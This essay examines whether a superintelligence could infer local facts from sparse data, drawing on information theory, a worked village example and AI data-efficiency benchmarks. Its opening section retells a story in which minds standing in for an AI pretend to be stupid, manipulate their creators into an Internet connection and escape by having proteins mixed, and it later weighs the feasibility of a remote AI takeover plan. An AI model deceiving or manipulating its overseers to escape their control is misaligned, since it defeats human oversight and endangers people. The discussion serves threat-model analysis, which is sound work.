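# Can a superintelligence work out local conditions from sparse data?

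## What is claimed and what is disputed

A superintelligence is usually understood to be a mind that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much such a mind could learn from sparse data, meaning evidence that is small or indirect relative to what someone wants to infer from it. Some hold that people use almost none of the information their senses deliver, and that a good enough reasoner could work out much of the world from very little evidence. Others answer that many particular facts about a place, a person or a moment have left no trace in any record, so even a perfect reasoner could not infer them.

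### The alien message and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a superintelligence could work out local conditions from sparse data. Yudkowsky is one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI.

In the story, humans play the part of the AI and aliens play its makers. The average person on this Earth would score 140 on today's IQ scale, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star each second, with a timing that makes sense only as seen from Earth. Each change carries one bit of information. After a month and a half and some four million bits, the flickering stops, and the bits form a grid. Two more grids follow at ten-year intervals. Physicists conclude that the grids are successive frames of a film from a universe with five dimensions of space, and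 by the fifth frame they can predict almost exactly what they will see. Over thousands of years the film shows tentacled creatures trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The humans decide that they are living in a simulation on the creatures' computer. They guess at the creatures' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and talk their way into an Internet connection. Then they get an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive by post, and the proteins inside assemble into machines that humans control. By then, half a billion years have passed on Earth in what was three days for the aliens.

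Yudkowsky claims that even Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently, and that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. He grants that any finite body of data can teach only so much, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. But he argues that people tend to imagine such limits as being of a familiar size, and compares this to expecting a flame-retardant suit to protect against a supernova because the supernova's power is bounded.

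titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym, replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply concedes a good deal. Going from no image of the world to a single image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds, and the next two frames rule out many more. After that the returns fall off fast, because the twenty-first frame of a steadily accelerating apple shows little that the first twenty did not. More raw data need not help either: in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records hardly more than a toy one. Deductions, titotal concludes, need observations that are "fit for purpose", at the right scale and with other influences out of the way, and intelligence cannot stand in for them.

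In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that more computing power always makes a chess program stronger because it sees the whole board and knows every rule, whereas a general or company founder sees only part of the situation and discovers the rest by trying things. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning, Lee writes that much of the knowledge that counts is "locked up in the brains and private databases" of millions of people and organisations. The AI company Thinking Machines later made the same point in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), which attributes the failure of planned economies to the "tacit, local, fleeting" nature of productive knowledge rather than to a shortage of intelligence.

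*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025), argues that powerful AI can codify local knowledge that people used to carry only in their heads, and so erode the advantage of the person on the spot. That may well happen, but it would happen because more local knowledge had been recorded. It gives no reason to think that a superintelligence could work out local conditions from sparse data.

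### General laws and local conditions

titotal and Lee are objecting to different things. titotal disputes that a superintelligence could infer general laws from little data, where a general law is a regularity, such as the law of falling bodies, that holds everywhere. Lee disputes that it could get hold of local conditions by thinking alone. A local condition, or local fact, is a particular fact about one place, person or moment that does not follow from general laws alone. Writers on both sides often run the two claims together, and an argument that settles one of them may leave the other where it was.

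Laws are easier to infer from sparse data than local facts are, for two reasons. Every observation that a law governs is evidence about it, so films of a stone falling in Peru and an apple falling in Kent are evidence about the same law. Laws also tend to be short, and if the true law is simple, a search for the simplest law that fits can succeed on surprisingly little evidence. Arthur Frost (2024), who adapted Yudkowsky's story for an animated video, spells out an assumption that is important to the plot, that the physicists expect from the start to find simple patterns behind the grids. Local facts, such as the name of someone's landlord, lack these advantages. They result from a long and accidental history, so the simplest guess is often wrong, and a film of one street may provide no evidence about the next.

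The story moves directly from inferring physical laws to inferring local conditions. Its physicists infer the aliens' physics from the grids. From the same film, its evolutionary psychologists then infer a particular fact about one species, that the aliens probably evolved asexually with occasional exchanges of genetic material. A reader of Frost's version objected that nobody can deduce how a creature reproduces from a video of it touching a rock, because too many different creatures could touch a rock in the same way. By the time the humans learn the details their escape depends on, they are no longer working from sparse data. They refine their picture of alien psychology in conversation, and they find the network protocols, the physics papers and the laboratories through the Internet connection.

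Readers of the original argued over the same gap in the comments. Nick doubted that an AI could work out human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since any number of alien species might just as easily have made the video. Marcello replied that the AI could work out the strength of gravity from the fall and the density of the air from small departures from the ideal curve. It could also learn something about how the camera works from lens flare, and get hints of how the camera's makers see from its three colour channels. Nick accepted that such clues narrow the possibilities somewhat, but held that they "still radically underdetermine manipulation strategies". He argued that many psychologies could arise on a planet of that size among creatures with that kind of colour vision, and that each would call for a different approach to manipulation.

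Both of them seem to be right, about different facts. The strength of gravity at the Earth's surface is a local condition, since the same laws give a different value on Mars, and it can be worked out from a sharp enough film. (A later commenter doubted that ordinary footage would be sharp enough to measure the air's effects.) This is possible because gravity acted on the rock being filmed, whereas the tempers of the people behind the camera affected it either not at all or too faintly to detect. The answer therefore depends on which local condition is in question, and assessing the claim means asking whether and how each one affected the data.

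Limits on local inference do not imply limits on AI in general. A commenter on the post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gives the example of an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed. Such a system would not be omniscient, but its abilities would still far exceed those of humans.

For an AI planning a takeover from a distance, the claim about local conditions matters more than the claim about laws of nature. The AI will have read the known laws in textbooks, so it gains little from being able to rediscover them. Whether its plan works without people on the spot depends on details such as which laboratory would fill an odd order and which clerk would call the police, and one wrong guess can expose the plan.

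### A village seen from far away

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A remote village of 1,000 households lies on the far bank of a river. A distant planner wants to bring food out across the river with the villagers' cooperation, so it wants to know whether the bridge still stands, whom people trust to settle quarrels, and which households hold a grain reserve. It has never had anyone in the village and cannot send anyone now. It has only a census table some years old, a road map, a crop survey of the whole district, and a haulage company's notice that lorries to the area are running late.

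Local conditions include whether a bridge is still standing, who settles a village's disputes, and which households have grain in reserve. A planner can use engineering to work out what load a sound bridge of a given design will bear, but not whether last month's flood carried a particular bridge away. The census may list a headman, while the villagers take their disputes to a retired schoolteacher whom no document mentions. A planner can learn little from the district's average harvest in the crop survey about which households have stored grain, and a household with a reserve may have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

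The three facts differ in how far evidence of them spreads. A fallen bridge disrupts traffic, which generates paperwork in distant offices, but the schoolteacher's standing is evident mainly in conversations that nobody writes down.

A planner can sometimes manage without knowing a local fact. Lee asked Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the idea of AI takeover, about the years of trial and error that new machines usually need. Bostrom answered that a smarter designer could look for a design robust enough to work without precise measurements. Similarly, the planner could send the food by boat and would not need to know the state of the bridge. The need for trust seems harder to avoid. A plan that needs the villagers to agree has to go through somebody they listen to, and approaching them through the wrong person may do more harm than not approaching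 them at all.

### Bayes' rule and the bridge

The planner can still reason about the bridge, and the standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. Yudkowsky's "Bayesian superintelligence" is, roughly, a mind that reasons by this rule.

The planner begins with a prior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner gives to the possible answers before seeing the data. If one in ten bridges of this kind, in similar terrain, is down at any given time, the prior that this bridge is down is 10%.

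Next the planner reads the notice about the lorries. How much it should change the planner's estimate depends on its likelihood under each hypothesis, which is the probability of seeing the notice if that hypothesis is true. Suppose there is an 80% chance of such a notice if the bridge is down and a 20% chance if it is standing, since mud and breakdowns also make lorries late. The notice is then four times as likely if the bridge is down.

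Imagine 100 villages in the same position. In 10 of them the bridge is down, and 8 of those produce a notice. In the other 90 the bridge stands, and 18 of those produce a notice as well. That makes 26 notices in all, of which 8 come from villages with a fallen bridge, and 8 out of 26 is about 31%. This is the posterior, the probability after the reasoner has updated the prior on the data. Bayes' rule puts the same steps in one line:

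P(down | notice) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The answer depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods, so 40% and 10% would have given the same result. The notice has tripled the probability that the bridge is down, but the bridge is still more likely to be standing. If no notice had come, the planner's estimate would have dropped to just under 3%, because only 2 of the 74 villages without a notice have lost their bridge.

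Greater intelligence can improve on the 31% estimate, up to a point. A more careful reader might notice that the haulier mentions a detour, judge that a notice with that wording is ten times as likely if the bridge is down as if it is standing, and raise the estimate to 53%. A second notice that copies the first would add nothing, however long the planner studied it, because the copy would look the same whether or not the bridge was standing.

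Even a perfect reader could not learn from the notice whom the villagers trust, assuming, as is natural, that lorries run late just as often whether people take their quarrels to the headman or to the schoolteacher. The two likelihoods are then equal, so their ratio is one and the posterior is the same as the prior. Nobody in the dispute rejects this arithmetic. Yudkowsky emphasizes how much a perfect reasoner could draw from even the tiniest correlation between a message and the world it came from. Nick objected that such clues can shift the probabilities and still leave far too many answers open for anyone to act on.

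## How much a given body of evidence can tell

Nick and Yudkowsky disagree about how far a clue narrows the possibilities, and information theory gives a way to measure this. The mathematician Claude Shannon founded the field with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which grew out of his work on telegraphs and telephones. The same mathematics sets a limit on how much any reader, however intelligent, can learn from a given body of evidence.

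### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon measured the information in a message by the logarithm of the number of alternatives it selects among. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two such answers pick out one of four possibilities, and ten pick out one of 1,024. Learning something that had probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely answers carry more information than likely ones. If one bridge in ten is down, learning that a particular bridge is down provides 3.32 bits, while learning that it still stands provides only 0.15.

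The entropy of an uncertain matter is the average of these amounts, or in other words the average number of bits needed to settle it. For a matter X whose possible answers x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

For the bridge, this comes to 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. It would be one bit if the bridge were as likely to be down as standing, and zero if the planner already knew which.

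Mutual information is the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. Write Y for the data, and H(X | Y) for the entropy of X that remains, on average, after a reasoner has seen them. Then

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The haulage company's notice about late lorries appears in 26 of the 100 villages. In those 26, the chance of a fallen bridge is 31%, which gives an entropy of 0.89 bits. In the other 74, the chance is just under 3% and the entropy is 0.18 bits. The average entropy over all 100 villages is 0.364 bits, compared with 0.469 at the start, so the mutual information between notice and bridge is about a tenth of a bit.

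A planner that receives the notice becomes less certain, because the probability rises from 10% to 31%, which is closer to an even chance. The gain in information comes from the villages where no notice arrives. Mutual information is an average over all the data that might have arrived, and a single message can raise or lower uncertainty.

### The ceiling on any reasoner

Mutual information is symmetrical. Data reduce uncertainty about the world by exactly as much as knowledge of the world would reduce uncertainty about the data:

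I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y)

The last step holds because H(Y | X) is never negative. So data cannot remove more bits of uncertainty than they contain, and they usually remove far fewer. The entropy of whether a notice comes is 0.83 bits, but only a tenth of a bit is about the bridge, and the rest comes from mud and breakdowns.

This derivation doesn't depend on the reasoner's ability, so the limit applies to every reasoner who starts from the same probabilities. A reasoner with better background knowledge starts with less uncertainty, which is an advantage, but a different one from getting more out of the data.

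In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky puts the limit another way, saying that one additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. This limit applies to the average, and a single bit can eliminate more. Suppose each hypothesis predicts with certainty either a bright flicker or a dim one, and the hypotheses predicting a bright one have total probability p. A bright flicker then eliminates 1 − p of the probability and a dim one eliminates p, so the expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If a bright flicker has only a 1% chance of occurring, it eliminates 99% of the probability when it occurs, but the expected loss is only about 2% because it occurs so rarely.

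Yudkowsky holds that nothing his imagined civilisation does comes near the limit set by Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates them all by Bayes' rule. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that a superintelligence will never come close to using its sensory data efficiently. This seems right for large bodies of data. A photograph can contain millions of bits, and a mind with a video feed will seldom be limited by receiving too few.

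The story's account of the limit should say that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity when the two have zero mutual information, rather than zero correlation. Correlation, in statistics, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and quantities with zero correlation can still depend on each other. Suppose the river is equally likely to be low, normal or high, and a ferry stops running in low water, when it would go aground, and in high water, when the current is too strong. Its stoppages have zero correlation with the water level because they are just as common in low water as in high. But whether the ferry is running shows whether the level is normal, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58. If anything, the correction helps Yudkowsky's side, since a reader who looks only for straight-line trends will miss evidence that a better reader could use.

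### A page about the village

Suppose the planner wants to know ten yes-or-no facts about each of the 1,000 households, such as whether it has grain in store, owns a boat or owes money to the headman. Assume each fact has a 10% prior probability of being true and is independent of the others. Each fact then has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the 10,000 facts together have an entropy of about 4,690 bits.

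Someone who has been to the village now sends a 300-word report. How much information it can carry depends on the entropy of English, which Shannon estimated with a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. A subject who knew the beginning of a passage guessed the next letter until the guess was right, then moved on to the following letter. With 100 letters known, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses each letter took, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, or roughly one. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent, the figure would be about 4.75 bits.

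Language models can play the same game with far more text in view. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four of them on text from the web and got figures within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of context. The figures kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, also found a rate consistent with one bit per character in 925 Reddit stories, with lower rates for children's stories and higher ones for poetry. A better predictor of English gets less new information from a page, so a mind that knew the language better than these models would put the ceiling lower.

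At six characters a word, counting spaces and punctuation, the report is about 1,800 characters long and carries roughly 1,800 bits. Even if every bit concerned the ten household facts and the planner used them perfectly, some 2,900 of the 4,690 bits would remain unknown. At Shannon's upper figure of 1.3 bits per letter, half would still be unknown.

The calculation assumes that the visitor writes ordinary prose, at one bit per character, and that the household facts are independent. Both assumptions are open to question. A visitor who had agreed on a compact code with the planner could use all 27 symbols equally often, at 4.75 bits each, and fit the whole list into about 1,000 characters. The household facts would not be fully independent, since families with boats may be more likely to have grain, and brothers may share a store. The true entropy is therefore lower than 4,690 bits, and a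 planner that knew such patterns would have less to learn. But the patterns would have to remove more than 60% of the uncertainty before a page of prose could cover the rest.

Identifying one person takes far less information. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, point out that 33 bits are enough to pick out anyone in the world, since 33 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than eight billion cases. Ordinary facts can quickly add up to that total. The digital-rights group EFF calculated that in 2007, when the total was 32.6 bits, knowing that someone lived in a particular part of Louisville, Kentucky, with 452 inhabitants, provided 23.8 of those bits.

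So a report can contain more than fifty times the information needed, in principle, to single out one person among eight billion, and still not contain enough to describe one village. The village has far more possible states than there are people, since 4,690 bits is enough to pick one item from a list whose length has more than 1,400 digits. Identifying a person also only selects a member of a known set of candidates. To learn whether that person keeps grain, the planner still needs a record that somebody made.

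### Thinking longer about the same data

A superintelligence might hope to make up for a short report by thinking about it for a very long time. The data-processing inequality limits what this can achieve. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use it as the usual first step in proving that no method at all can solve a given problem. Let V be the fact in question, Y the data, and V̂ (read "V-hat") any estimate that a reasoner forms from the data alone. Then

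I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; Y)

An estimate of a fact cannot contain more information about that fact than the data it is based on. This holds whether the reasoner summarised the data, ran a billion simulations on them or debated them with copies of itself, because the fact affects the estimate only through the data.

In practice, thinking longer about the same data often helps a great deal, because nobody sees everything the data imply at once. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and that computation can create usable information for an observer without it. Computation can therefore bring a real reasoner closer to the limit of what can be learned from the data, but it does not raise that limit.

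New data does raise it, and intelligence can help in choosing which data to get. Suppose the planner could ask a well-informed villager yes-or-no questions to find out which of the 1,000 households have grain. Asking about one household at a time would take 1,000 questions, each worth 0.469 bits. If the planner instead asks whether any of seven households has grain, the chance of a "no" is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%, and the answer is worth almost a full bit. Scarlett and Cevher discuss this kind of questioning, called group testing, which began with pooled medical tests. The best possible series of questions would still take about 470 answers on average, because no yes-or-no answer is ever worth more than one bit. Intelligence can therefore roughly halve the number of questions, but the planner still needs someone to ask.

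### From missing bits to wrong guesses

An entropy of so many bits does not by itself show how often a planner will go wrong. Fano's inequality supplies the link.

Suppose the district keeps an emergency grain store at one of 1,024 equally likely sites. Finding it takes 10 bits, and the planner's evidence is worth 4. By the data-processing inequality, at least 6 bits of uncertainty remain on average once the planner has named its best guess. Somebody who knew the answer could remove them in two steps. The first is to say whether the guess is right, which is worth at most one bit. Only if it is wrong does the second step follow, which is to say which of the other 1,023 sites is the right one, worth at most 10 bits. So 6 can be no more than 1 + 10 × P(wrong), and any guesser, of any intelligence, is wrong at least half the time. For M equally likely answers the general rule is

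P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I(V; Y) + 1) / log₂ M

Most evidence leaves a higher error rate than the minimum set by the inequality. If the four bits narrow the field to 64 equally likely sites, the planner's guess is right one time in 64. Evidence that identifies the exact site in 40% of cases and gives no information in the rest is also worth four bits, but it lets the planner guess right about 40% of the time. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the planner would need at least 8.5 bits.

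A plan that tolerates approximate answers needs less evidence. If the planner can search a whole group of 32 neighbouring sites, it only has to choose among 32 groups, which takes 5 bits. With 4 bits of evidence, it could then identify the right group four times in five. This corresponds, in terms of bits, to Bostrom's suggestion about designs that work without precise measurements.

### The limit set by noise

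Some evidence is weak because chance affects every observation. Suppose the planner must find out whether boats can cross the river on 50% of days or on 55%, and accepts a 5% risk of error either way. Each day's report is one observation.

After n independent days, the share of days on which boats crossed will typically differ from the true rate by about 0.5/√n. The natural rule is to draw a line at 52.5% and choose whichever rate lies on the same side as the observed share. For the error to stay at 5%, the line has to lie 1.645 typical deviations from each rate. That gives

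0.025 = 1.645 × 0.5/√n

and n comes out at about 1,080, or nearly three years of daily reports. No analyst can do better with a fixed number of days, because the count of successful crossings already contains everything in the record that bears on the rate. A planner free to stop as soon as the count became lopsided enough would need about half as many days on average, but it would still have to wait for them.

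The number is so large because each day's report carries very little information. If the two rates are equally likely beforehand, one report provides about 0.0018 bits about which is true, while getting down to a 5% chance of error requires 0.71 bits. Scarlett and Cevher give the rule that observations that are independent once the true rate is fixed together provide at most the sum of the information each provides alone. By this cruder argument, the planner needs at least 0.71/0.0018, or nearly 400, days of reports.

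Noise is much less of an obstacle when the difference is large. Telling 50% from 75% with the same risk of error takes only about 40 observations. The number required grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the observations needed.

### Repeated and correlated evidence

Those 1,080 days are enough only if they are independent, but a flood that stops the boats on Monday will probably stop them on Tuesday too. The second report then adds less information than the first, so the planner needs more than three years of reports.

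The general rule is that two pieces of evidence carry what the first carries plus whatever the second adds for a reader who already has the first:

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁)

The last term is zero for an exact copy. Yudkowsky accepts this too, and writes that a redundant message can convey no more than its compressed version. His alien message is highly redundant. The second group of 32 flickers differs from the first in only seven places. The message's four million flickers would therefore compress to well under four million bits.

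Sources that partly overlap fall in between. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits tend to be remarkably low. Consider a simple case in which n officials each estimate the village's total grain stock. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ (rho), perhaps because all of them started from the same crop survey. The average of their estimates is then worth

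n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, ten officials are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth slightly less than two. What a more intelligent reader can do is notice that the officials share a source and avoid the false confidence of counting them as ten.

Combining sources can also reveal facts that no single source contains. One office might hold a list of grain stores by plot number, and another a register that matches plot numbers to families. Either document alone may reveal nothing about which family has grain, but together they show this for every family on the list. The pair then carries more information than the sum of what each document carries alone. This is consistent with Scarlett and Cevher's rule because the two documents are not independent once the facts are fixed. A planner able to read every archive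 at once would find many such pairs that no human clerk has compared. This is probably the best reason to expect a superintelligence to learn more from existing records than people have. The ceiling still applies to the two documents taken together, and the method works only if someone has written both.

### A few bits that matter

Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so bits measure how much uncertainty a message removes, not how much depends on the answer. A yes-or-no question with a 10% prior has an entropy of 0.469 bits whether it is about the state of the bridge or one family's debt to the headman, but only the state of the bridge determines whether the lorries can get across.

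The ceiling therefore limits how much a planner can learn, but not how useful that information is. To bring in food with the villagers' cooperation, the planner needs to know whom they trust, but it can do without most of the 4,690 bits. Picking one person out of 4,000 inhabitants takes at most about 12 bits, less than 1% of what the 300-word report can carry. One line would be enough if it said that people take their quarrels to the schoolteacher. But if the visitor wrote all 300 words about potato blight, the planner would still have to guess whom the villagers trust, even though the report could carry its full 1,800 bits.

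## Data efficiency and the cost of inference

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Every real learner misses some of the information in its data, and some miss much more than others. An extremely data-efficient superintelligence could come close to the limit of what can be learned about a place from sparse data. This section covers how efficient present systems are and what a more efficient one would gain.

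Prior knowledge and speed can both look like data efficiency from the outside. Suppose the planner wants to tell from a haulage notice whether a bridge is down or the road is merely muddy, and has a file of old notices with a record of what had happened each time. A learner that gets nine in ten right after studying 50 old notices is more data-efficient than one that needs 500. A retired haulier might do as well without studying any, because of already knowing that drivers write "detour" only when they cannot get through. A fast computer might read 500 notices in a second but still need all of them, so its speed would not help if the file held only 50.

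### Two learners and a billion hypotheses

Suppose a billion hypotheses about a district are equally likely and exactly one is true. Each day brings one yes-or-no observation, which contradicts half of the hypotheses still on the list. A perfect learner strikes out all of those. After 30 days it has one hypothesis left, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. A weaker learner notices only half of the contradictions, so it strikes out a quarter of its list each day. After n days it has

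10⁹ × (3/4)ⁿ

hypotheses left, and this falls to about one when n is 72.

Each day, the perfect learner rules out half of the remaining hypotheses and the weaker learner rules out a quarter. The weaker learner takes about 2.4 times as long, rather than twice as long, because each day's share is taken from what is left. In bits, the perfect learner gains one a day and the weaker learner gains log₂(4/3), or about 0.415. The ratio is the same for any number of hypotheses. With a trillion, the perfect learner would need about 40 days and the weaker learner about 96.

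Now suppose the observations stop after 20 days. The perfect learner has about 950 hypotheses left and the weaker one about 3.2 million, which could easily be the difference between a usable plan and none. The perfect learner has already taken a full bit from each observation, the most a yes-or-no observation can carry on average, so a superintelligence starting from the same billion hypotheses would also be left with about 950. If the weaker learner kept its notes, it can go back over the 20 observations, find the contradictions it missed, and get down to about 950 too, but no further.

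### Learning in training

A language model learns in two ways. During training, its developers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a huge body of text well. When it later works on a task, the parameters usually stay fixed, but the model can still learn from the conversation or its own notes. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that training had become little more data-efficient over the previous few years, and that AI had improved mainly because companies fed it more and better data. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the gap close to a millionfold, which fits the top of that range, but at 10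 trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold. He also compares self-driving cars with a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours. The cars needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 years of looking at the world count as practice.

The human genome takes up about three gigabytes, far too little to hold the parameters of a model that runs to terabytes. Patel uses this to answer the common reply that evolution did our training for us. Evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning than the results of it. People born blind or deaf are no less intelligent, though they miss much of the data that others take in through their eyes and ears. This counts against another reply, that people also learn from vast amounts of sensory data.

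A third reply is that bigger models need less data, so size might close the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in what AI researchers call the Chinchilla paper, fitted a formula for a model's prediction error L:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When developers split a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its former value without raising the error, so developers could cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. Either figure is far smaller than a gap of thousands or more, if the formula holds that far outside its tested range.

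The token counts are not a fair comparison, because a frontier model learns more law, medicine and foreign languages than any one person knows. The effort needed to teach a new skill to a model that has finished its general training is better evidence. Patel reports that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write worked examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

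Others who disagree about much else also doubt how much data efficiency has improved. The research organisation Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), finds it unclear how much more data-efficient language model training has become. Tom Reed, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), cites two researchers who attribute most of the gain in capability per unit of computing to better data rather than better algorithms.

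This inefficient use of data may hardly matter to the companies, because a model has to learn a skill only once and can then use it in billions of sessions. That advantage doesn't extend to local conditions, since a particular village has its own quarrels and nobody can supply a million examples of them. For a distant planner, how much a system can learn within a single task matters much more, and the record on that is very different.

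### Learning within a task

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest test of this kind of learning. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test puts a system in a game it has never seen, on a 64 by 64 grid with up to 16 colours. The system can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but it isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. It has to find out by trying things, then use what it has learned on a series of harder levels. The designers leave out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", and make each game different from existing ones, so that a system gains as little as possible from what it has read.

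The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people take. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the designers ranked those who finished by the number of actions they took and used the middle performer as the baseline. If that person needed h actions and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for the level. A system that takes 100 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this formula heavily penalizes aimless exploration, since a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline.

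Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the fifth. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth, which earns 0.25 for that level, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

The score counts only actions that affect the game. A system may think for as long as it likes between moves, so the score leaves out speed of thought and comes close to measuring data efficiency alone. A player who has worked out every rule can still waste moves through bad planning, so the foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) slightly overstates the link when it equates action efficiency with learning efficiency.

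When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A model could score 70.3% by finishing every level with 19% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest.

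In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from move to move and condenses the history when it grows too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of these two changes on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

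Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the jump to the harness, meaning the software around the model. This seems only partly right, because the harness preserved the model's reasoning but the model had to infer the rules of the game itself. The gap between the scores does show that a learner that loses track of what it has tried needs extra moves to find it out again, however well it reasons about each move.

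Smaller systems have also done well by taking careful notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the foundation's competition that ran for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, then write down which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. The entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder built it for these tests, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than the Astra results.

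At launch, ARC Prize also reported that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Constantin reports that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics, so the exact percentage may be unreliable. But it is hard to dispute that within eight months, AI systems went from failing almost completely to learning unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people do. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist and frequent AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive, but he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

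The main difficulty for a distant planner is that it lacks the feedback available to a player of ARC-AGI-3, which can press a key, see what happens and choose the next key accordingly. The game's rules also carry over from one level to the next, so almost every move provides evidence about later ones. Learning that one household has grain is much weaker evidence about the household next door. The results suggest that an AI could learn local conditions quickly if somebody in the village answered its questions, but they are not evidence that it could do so from a census table and a road map.

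### What better efficiency would buy

Yudkowsky expects a great deal from better data efficiency because he thinks people already have far more evidence than they need. In *Einstein's Arrogance* he supposes that it takes 29.3 bits to single out general relativity from its rivals, about enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion. Since no human brain is perfectly efficient, he reasons, Einstein probably had "overwhelmingly more evidence" than a perfect reasoner would have needed. If that is typical, many answers that people are still looking for are already implied by data they have collected.

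Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is more cautious in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much additional intelligence would help when other things are scarce, and lists missing data among the limits. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He is still optimistic about AI in general, and predicts in the same essay that it could bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within a decade. He expects intelligence to find ways around the other limits over time, partly by designing better experiments.

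These two views are largely compatible. Whether efficiency or data is the bottleneck depends on whether the existing data can distinguish between the remaining answers. According to Yudkowsky, Einstein had data that could, but the particle physicists do not, and a more efficient reasoner would only realize this sooner.

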